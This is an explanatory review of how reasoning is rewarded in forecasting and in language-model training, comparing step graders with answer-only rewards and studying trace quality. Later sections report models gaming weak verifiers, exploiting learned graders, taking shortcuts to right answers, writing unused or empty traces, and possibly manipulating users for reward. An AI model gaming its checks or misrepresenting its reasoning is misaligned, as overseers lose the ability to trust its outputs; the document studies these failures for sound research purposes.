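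The researchers measured each forecast's accuracy relative to the median of up to eleven forecasts that other people had just made on the same question. The combined score correlated at .19 with this measure, compared with .06 for older methods of text analysis. When they averaged each forecaster's results over a season, the correlations were .51 and .39. These are higher because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck in single outcomes.

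The patterns were better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their combined pattern score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 Brier points from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. A very high score therefore predicted little more accuracy than a middling one. Using these scores to choose which forecasts to include in a crowd average barely improved the average. Choosing people by their average pattern scores worked better, but past accuracy was still the best single predictor of their future accuracy.

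### Human raters against the patterns

Karvetski and colleagues compared the patterns in 5,190 of the rationales with usefulness ratings from the tournament's final season. They repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a later experiment, whose questions resolved in 2025. Readers in that experiment rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. The table shows correlations with the writer's accuracy.

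| | Human ratings | Sixty patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| Tournament, forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| Later experiment, single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| Later experiment, forecasters | .33 | .46 |

In the tournament, the patterns did much better than the human ratings on single forecasts. The gap between the two on forecasters was not quite statistically significant, with only 141 people in that comparison. In the later experiment, the human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts, and the patterns did clearly better on forecasters.

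The tournament comparison was also uneven. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability along with the rationale, but the human raters saw only the rationale. They therefore couldn't judge whether the two agreed, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight. The researchers also chose the patterns' weights to predict accuracy, but used a plain average of the human ratings. The raters were asked to judge usefulness and the application of the training, not to guess whether the forecaster was right.

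Another worry is that GPT-4o's training data might have included how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, leading it to give lower ratings to arguments for outcomes that didn't happen. The later experiment largely rules this out as the whole explanation, because the patterns still predicted accuracy on questions that resolved well after the model's training data ended.

Disagreement between raters doesn't explain their weak result in the tournament. Two raters' scores for the same rationales had an average correlation of only .33, which is low, but each rationale had about eleven ratings. If all raters agreed to that extent, the reliability of the average would be

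$$\frac{11 \times 0.33}{1 + 10 \times 0.33} \approx 0.84$$

where 1 would mean no noise at all. Adjusting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation of .07 to less than .08. The raters collectively had a fairly stable opinion, and it had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate.

Readers tended to give high ratings to rationales based on facts and low ratings to those based on gut feeling or vague generalities, which broadly matches what predicted accuracy. But extreme confidence made almost no difference to their ratings, even though it was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy in the researchers' model once they accounted for the other patterns.

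### Paying for length

The raters' largest mistake was giving too much weight to length. In the tournament sample, the square root of the word count correlated .62 with the average rating and −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. In the later experiment, it correlated .53 with helpfulness ratings, more than any of the sixty patterns did. For single forecasts, the ratings in that experiment still tracked accuracy about as well as the patterns did, so ratings can have some value even when raters prefer longer explanations.

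Rewarding explanations for being useful to readers is risky because it can encourage longer explanations without making forecasts more accurate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that length was probably a sign of thoroughness in their data, because writers had no strong incentive to write more. Grading people on their explanations gives them that incentive. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that in the tournament's final season, trained people working alone wrote an average of 46 words per rationale without process grading and 62 with it. The two groups' accuracy was practically identical.

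The sixty patterns could have a similar problem if someone turned them into a reward, as developers have done with other rubrics. Karvetski and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Good forecasters may mention base rates because they have thought about them, but a writer rewarded for mentioning base rates can do so without thinking. In the researchers' one piece of experimental evidence, people randomly assigned to training in probability scored higher on patterns such as statistical reasoning. But those people were learning how to forecast and were not rewarded for displaying the patterns.

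## Step-by-step grading in mathematics

Reasoning is easier to study in school mathematics than in forecasting. A competent reader can usually tell whether each step of a solution is right, while readers can disagree about the quality of a forecaster's reasoning, and a single outcome doesn't settle the disagreement. In 2022 DeepMind used school mathematics for the first thorough comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps, and OpenAI ran a much larger experiment in 2023. Both found advantages in grading the steps. Yet by 2025 DeepSeek had trained a leading reasoning model in mathematics by checking only its answers.

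### How a step grader works

Suppose that 20 students scored 80 on a test, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The class average is 84. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper on OpenAI's experiment, print a model's solution that goes wrong in the middle. Shortened, it runs:

1. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
2. That equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.
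3. That comes to 1680 + 720 + 100 = 2500.
4. The average is 2500 ÷ 30 = 83.33.

Step 2 turns one of the 100s into an 80. Steps 3 and 4 are correct arithmetic on the wrong total.

An answer key shows only that 83.33 is wrong. A person grading the steps marks step 1 as correct and step 2 as incorrect, and can stop there. Developers collect many such marks and train a language model, called a process reward model, to predict them. The model estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If the four steps above got 0.98, 0.04, 0.6 and 0.7 (made-up figures), the solution would score about 0.016, while four steps at 0.97 would score about 0.89. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 would score only 0.54.

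The alternative is an answer-trained grader, or outcome reward model. It learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong according to an answer key. It has no key when it grades a new solution, so it must predict from the text whether the answer is right. Its training labels also don't show where a wrong solution failed, so it has to learn to locate errors from many examples.

Developers can use either grader to choose the best of many finished solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

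### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of *correctly* answered problems where people found at least one wrong step in the solution.

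The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They trained another using only the problems' final answers. This version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, and they repeated the cycle. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a grader's help.

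| What the model learned from | How researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
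| Answer-trained grader's scores | Answer-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, models trained to reach right answers did almost as well on final answers as models trained to imitate people, but their reasoning was flawed far more often. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It reached the right answer, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

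The reasoning error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if two raters must both see an error, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The 11.4% figure ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% in the same way.

Training a model to imitate good steps is also different from having a grader score the model's own steps. The fairest test of step grading in the table compares the two graders on the model that learned from human solutions, and the differences there are small. The step-trained grader had little data of its own. The researchers started with a copy of the answer-trained grader and trained it on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

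The grader trained on answers also learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. This is partly expected, because when a solution starts well and fails later, a grader reading the good opening should predict success, which agrees with the step labels but not with the answer label. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern on final steps, where there are no later mistakes to predict. They suspect that it is easier for a model to recognize valid steps than to work out the answer. This may explain why training the model on that grader's scores, instead of directly on right answers, cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

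### 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and to models built from GPT-4. They paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions and published the labels as PRM800K. After filtering, the dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

They mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their current step grader, because these would expose the grader's mistakes. In a smaller simulation, choosing data this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. The labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, so their judgments of the steps were not entirely independent of the outcome.

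The researchers then had one fixed model generate up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each grader selected the solution it scored highest. The step-trained grader's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of the answer-trained grader, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained grader was right 72.9% of the time, the answer-trained grader 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

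Lightman and colleagues used the graders only to select among solutions. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions on either grader's scores, so the experiment did not test reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), credits the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread as saying that this model was trained on such rewards. It also argues that step grading is safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that in mathematics it achieves this without reducing performance. That's a reasonable hope about training, but the experiment only showed that a step-trained grader selects solutions well.

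Another weakness of the main comparison was that the two graders learned from different solutions, and the answer-trained one had about ten times as many. So the researchers ran a smaller version in which their best step grader supplied the labels instead of humans. They trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a mark for each step, a single verdict on whether every step was sound, and a check of the final answer. The step marks worked best and the answer check worst. The single verdict did better than the answer check because it did not credit solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps, and the step marks did better still because they also located the mistake.

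Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind's graders performed almost equally well because DeepMind had so few step labels. In their own data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of answer labels, and adding more step labels gave better results than the answer labels did.

### Three meanings of a good step

A step can be good because it is valid, because it helps a reader, or because it is likely to lead to the right answer. These qualities often coincide, but they are different things to reward.

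OpenAI's labelers came closest to judging whether each step was valid. They marked a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also made progress. Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2% on the test problems, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%, so the distinction hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions. It mattered more when the labelers built solutions one approved step at a time, because these solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made no progress.

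Helpfulness is harder to agree on. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step grader for models that search documents before answering, and uses a language model to label the steps. The researchers compared that model's labels with a frontier model's, measuring agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful new information. The last figure is imprecise because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, but it suggests that a reward for useful steps would depend heavily on the judge.

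The chance of reaching the right answer is the easiest of the three to measure without people.

### Step labels made from answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they had a model complete the solution eight times from that point and compared each final answer with the correct one. Their "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Their "hard" label, which they used for training, is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

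The only contact with the truth here is the answer key, so these labels are outcome signals in another form. Let $v_t$ be the chance of finishing correctly after step $t$, with $v_0$ the chance at the start and $v_H$ equal to 1 or 0 once the answer is known. If each step's reward is the change it makes to that chance, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_H - v_0$$

which is the final result minus a starting value that the solution can't affect. In the class-average problem, OpenAI's model succeeded in 93.5% of its attempts. If the chance went from there to 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 over the four steps, nearly all the blame would fall on step 2, and the total would be −0.935. The outcome reward hasn't changed, but it now falls on the step responsible.

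Rewarding $v_t$, the chance of success, is riskier than rewarding the change in it. A model that restates the question when its chance of success is 0.9 would receive another 0.9 for a step that made no progress, whereas a reward for the change would be zero. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that an inferior strategy can score highest when the reward is the chance of success, but not when it is the change in that chance.

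Labels of this kind can also be wrong about whether a step is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but completions from that point would reach the correct answer, 1/4, so the step would be labeled good. On difficult problems, valid steps can be labeled bad. OpenAI's model solved one trigonometry problem in 0.1% of its attempts. If the chance of success were still 0.1% after a valid first step, the probability that at least one of eight completions succeeded would be $1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$, so the hard label would almost always be "bad".

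The labels were still useful, and Wang and colleagues tested them in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1% when they rewarded each step with their grader's score, and to 81.8% when they used a grader trained on final answers. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with their step grader and to 31.3% with the answer-trained one.

Later methods do not need the completions. If a grader is trained on answer labels, its score for a partial solution is ideally an estimate of $v_t$, so *AutoPSV* (2024) treats a sharp drop in the score as a probable mistake. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution, and rewards it only when the overall verdict matches the answer label. The step verdicts improve because they help the grader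 get the overall verdict right.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

DeepSeek researchers had worked on *Math-Shepherd*, but the company decided against step graders for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people are too expensive at scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned grader, so developers must keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek acknowledges that step graders are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the failed attempt.

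DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with rewards only for right answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the 500 MATH problems from OpenAI's experiment, it scored 95.9% with single attempts. Two years earlier, OpenAI's best method for choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem had reached 78.2%. DeepSeek started from a much stronger model, so this doesn't prove that rewarding answers works better than grading steps, but it does show that rewarding answers can be enough to reach high accuracy.

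DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve.

### What theory can establish

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't take far more data than learning from step-by-step rewards. Many researchers had assumed it must, because one verdict has to cover a long chain of steps. Given many recorded attempts, each with a total reward, the team's method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals, much like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. A learning algorithm can then use these step rewards as if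 someone had supplied them.

With high probability, the error in predicting how well a new strategy will do is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the bound fails. The coverage $C$ is the largest factor by which the new strategy takes any action in any situation more often than the recorded attempts did. Learning from feedback on every step also requires this kind of coverage, so by this measure learning from outcomes is no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. These factors can be large. With coverage fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data to keep the same bound.

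Surprisingly, $C$ concerns single steps. Suppose the recorded attempts choose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new strategy always takes the first. It takes that action twice as often at any one step, so $C$ is 2. But it follows its complete path $2^{10} = 1024$ times as often, and a simpler analysis would require data in proportion to that number. The proof avoids this requirement because different paths pass through the same situations, which stops errors in the step rewards from canceling out unnoticed.

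In a language model, different paths never reach the same situation, because each situation consists of all the text so far. By the last word, the situation contains the entire path, so $C$ becomes as large as the factor for complete paths. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, since both need the same coverage, but the guarantee becomes very weak for both.

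The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards and that the data come from a fixed collection of past attempts, but GRPO generates new attempts as it trains. A human mark for validity is also not a share of the final score. A solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer earns the full total, so analyzing the totals cannot reveal that the reasoning was invalid. The theorem concerns how much data it takes to learn to get good outcomes.

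### A small model in 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares rewarding steps with rewarding answers, using GRPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The model scored 63.73% on the test problems when trained with a reward for steps alone, and 53.75% with a reward for answers alone. The untrained model scored 33.13%, but it had to answer without writing out any working, so some of the improvement may come from allowing the model to write out its working.

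A program computed the step reward by comparing the numbers in the model's steps with those in a reference solution. It rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty for excessive length. This applies scored accuracy to the reasoning, so persuasive writing can't raise the reward, but a valid solution that takes a different route can go unrewarded.

A gap of ten points on 1,319 problems is too large to blame on the choice of problems, but the study reports only one result per condition, so it's unclear how much the gap would change if the training were repeated. The abstract's claim that step rewards also produced more valid reasoning conflicts with the study's results. In a small sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces were valid after training on steps alone, compared with 40% after training on answers alone. The model trained on steps wrote longer solutions that more often contradicted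 themselves.

### How all of this can be true

Choosing among finished solutions tests a grader less severely than training does, because the solutions stay fixed, while a model in training shifts towards whatever the grader overrates. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem even in selection. On the easiest problems, their answer-trained grader did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it might overrate. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tested newer models in both settings. When picking from 128 solutions to MATH problems by a 3-billion-parameter model, a step-trained grader scored 54.6% and an answer-trained one 49.2%. But when existing step graders supplied the reward in training, the reward could keep rising while accuracy fell. OpenAI's result and DeepSeek's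 decision are therefore compatible.

DeepSeek's worry about exploitation applies mainly to learned graders. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes a model that predicts whether a step is good from a program that checks it. The small-model study was able to use a program because GSM8K includes worked solutions that list each calculation, but most reasoning has no such reference.

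The model's strength also matters. The small-model study used five responses per question. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all five will be wrong $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. An answer check then gives no training signal, because GRPO needs responses with different rewards, but a step reward can still favor the response that got furthest. With DeepSeek's 16 responses, all would be wrong about 19% of the time, and a stronger model would have a better chance on each attempt.

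None of this contradicts the theorem, which limits how much data an algorithm needs if it uses outcome feedback well. GRPO with an answer check doesn't reconstruct the value of each step. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

Most of these comparisons count only final answers, so they do not test DeepMind's finding about flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expected that problem to be worse outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers also favors sound steps to some extent. But an assistant rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction might get more reward by manipulating them.

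## What rewarding only the final answer does to the reasoning

DeepMind's model reached the right number of face masks after stating that there are two days in a day, a step that didn't justify the answer. People often confuse this fault with two others. A trace can be unused, meaning the model would have given the same answer without it, or unreadable, meaning nobody else can follow it to the answer. Each fault can occur without the others. A model may write out a clear, valid solution after its answer is already fixed, or it may depend heavily on notes that make no sense to anyone else. An outcome reward doesn't penalize any of these faults if the answer is right.

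### Testing whether a trace is used and whether it is enough

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models by rewarding only the final answer and tracked two properties of their reasoning traces.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace short, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every possible cut and average the results:

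$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

For example, the equation 91a + 101 = 2103 has the solution 22. If the researchers cut the trace at only four points, and the model gives 22 a probability of 0.1 at the first three and 0.9 at the last, the score is about 0.40 (with logarithms to base 2). If the probability is 0.9 at all four points, the score is zero, even if the algebra looks good.

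Sufficiency measures whether another model can get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = 1 \ \text{ if } a_1 = a_2, \ \text{ and } 0 \ \text{ if } a_1 \neq a_2$$

where $a_1$ is the second model's answer when it sees the question and $a_2$ is its answer when it doesn't. A trace that gets as far as 91a = 2002 is sufficient, because anyone can do the division. One of the trained models answered a small sudoku with a trace that only restated the rules and promised to apply them. Without the grid, nobody could fill in the numbers from that.

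As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, sufficiency is a lenient test, because a trace can pass with steps missing. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct.

### Forty tasks

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from a collection of automatically generated puzzles and problems. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

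Neither measure fell on a majority of tasks, so the results don't show that answer rewards generally harm reasoning, but they do show that accuracy can rise while the trace gets worse. In an extreme case, a Llama model's trace for one type of number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the formatting instructions.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model improved at some tasks without improving its reasoning because those tasks didn't require it to reason, so they trained the same model again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer immediately. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the reasoning version was about 18 points more accurate. When the trace doesn't affect the answer, rewarding only the answer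 creates no pressure to improve the trace.

Rewarding only the final verdict can also weaken the reasons given by models trained as graders. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), graders rewarded only for reaching the right verdict came to justify it with generic claims, such as that one response was more correct, without any evidence. They were still about as accurate as graders also rewarded for their reasons.

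The 40-task result is limited because the tasks are mostly puzzles that a small model could already partly solve, and the traces were short. Training on the hardest problems in the MATH collection instead raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the pattern in which large accuracy gains come with better traces.

### Two remedies

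One remedy is to show the model good traces before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then rewarded right answers as before. Without this preparation, causal importance ended around 0.05, sufficiency below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Even two or eight examples helped noticeably. Accuracy also rose with more examples, to roughly 50% to 63% in the better-prepared versions. But the examples taught the model how to solve the tasks as well as how to write out its reasoning, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from clearer traces.

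The other remedy needs no examples. The researchers added one of the two measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

When the answer reward and the added reward both had a weight of 1, the rewarded measure rose and the other measure usually rose too, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Three further training runs with the causal-importance reward also ended with similar accuracy, although they improved more slowly at first. The added reward didn't reliably help on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at the start.

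A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers repeated the test after deleting any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained. A model can also raise its causal importance score without reasoning any better, by getting worse at answering early, and the repeated test doesn't rule that out.

The added rewards also don't make the reasoning correct. In one trace, a model trained with them counts the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It writes a binary number containing eight ones, then gives the count as 16, but the correct count is 17. The trace is still more concrete than a vague promise to count the digits, and it lets a reader find the mistake.

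### Unused traces in larger models

Large reasoning models also write text that they don't need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in three ways: from the model's internal activity, by cutting the trace short and forcing an answer, and by having another model read the trace so far. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the answer could be predicted from internal activity long before the second model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 the two kinds of prediction improved at almost the same rate. Stopping the trace as soon as the prediction from internal activity was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

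Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at questions where the trace helped. Even there, a single sentence usually settled the answer, on average around the middle of the trace. The position of that sentence varied more with the model than with task difficulty. A Gemma model often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

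They also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the settling point, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still has some effect. Some of it consists of checks, which can be useful even when they find no mistake and leave the answer unchanged.

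Neither study compared the same model before and after training that rewarded only the final answer, so neither shows how much of the unused text comes from that reward.

### Traces that others can't follow

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for correct answers, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how readable traces from 12 models were by giving growing portions of them to much weaker models and recording how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking in the top three for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The 12 models differ in size,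 data and training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding answers.

Reasoning traces that people find hard to read can still be useful for training models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated four types of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. They found DeepSeek-R1's traces hardest to follow and step-by-step traces generated by a program easiest. Each person saw only five examples, but the difference in ratings was large. The researchers also trained four small models on each type of trace, and DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of them. The program's traces, which a reward for readability would have favored, were the least useful for training, worse than even summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces.

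### Right answers by shortcut

A trace can be used and readable but still wrong. Yu and colleagues print a solution that finds the area between two V-shaped lines, as an example of how training on MATH had improved the traces. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trace describes it as a triangle with two corners outside the region and calculates the triangle's area, which also happens to be 4.5. This solution would get full marks if graded against an answer key. Developers have since tried rubrics that deny such solutions the reward.

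Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a related problem they call "solution hacking", in which a model guesses or searches for the answer instead of doing the reasoning that the question is meant to test. They count a solution as a shortcut if it replaces an essential step, the replacement avoids the skill being tested, and the remaining argument doesn't independently establish the answer.

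Testing a candidate answer can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. One model, asked to identify a metal salt, derived an equation from the data, tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. Another model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that its metal content matched the stated 81%, and stopped. It never calculated the metal content of the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't shown that the sulfate was the only candidate that fit.

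To find shortcuts at scale, the researchers had scientists with PhDs label 300 solutions, then used those labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three models. A solution counted as a shortcut if most of the panel labeled it one, and no model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

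The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The table shows results for some of the 11 models on the two harder sets combined. The last column counts only right answers reached without a shortcut.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that used a shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
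|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Discounting shortcuts changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 falls from first to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second.

Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But that comparison comes from a labeled sample that deliberately included many suspicious solutions. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions actually used one. A separate correction, based on how often experts found shortcuts among flagged and unflagged solutions, supports the lower-bound claim better. It raised the estimated shortcut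 rate in mathematics from 31% to about 37% for the three models whose solutions the experts had labeled.

The definition of a shortcut is also open to dispute. One of the paper's main examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the number's sixth root, then tested nearby numbers until a sequence gave the right product. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the correct answer.

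Step grading doesn't reliably catch these shortcuts, because every step of a numerical search can be correct. When the researchers tried a checker that looked only for faulty steps, it passed 15% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones.

### Does the reward cause the shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that models learn shortcuts from training that rewards only the final answer, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and giving up never does. Their comparison of model versions is mixed evidence. Newer GPT and Gemini models used fewer shortcuts than older ones, and so did successive versions of Claude Opus until 4.8, which used more than 4.7. The developers' rewards aren't public, so these trends don't identify the cause.

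*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. In its puzzles, a model reads descriptions of some trains and has to give a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars first, so the list fails but a real rule still passes.

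The researchers trained two identical models, one with each checker. Partway through training, the model with the weak checker began to earn rewards for answers that failed the strict test, and the gap between its results on the two checks kept growing. The other model showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that a weak answer check can produce shortcuts, at least in one kind of logic puzzle. A better answer check fixed the problem without anyone grading the reasoning. It worked because the requested answer was a rule that a program could retest with the names changed.

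Research is divided on whether training amplifies shortcuts or models mostly had them beforehand. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings on both sides.

There is also a case that answer rewards improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from the assumption that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Let $a$ be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, $b$ the chance after unsound reasoning, and $c$ the share of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward in a large group is $ca + (1-c)b$, so the average GRPO advantage of a sound response is

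$$\frac{a - [ca + (1-c)b]}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. Training then makes sound reasoning more common on average, even though it also rewards individual flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

Researchers tested this on mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, using another model to judge its reasoning. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the tested model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning, whether it had one attempt or 1,024.

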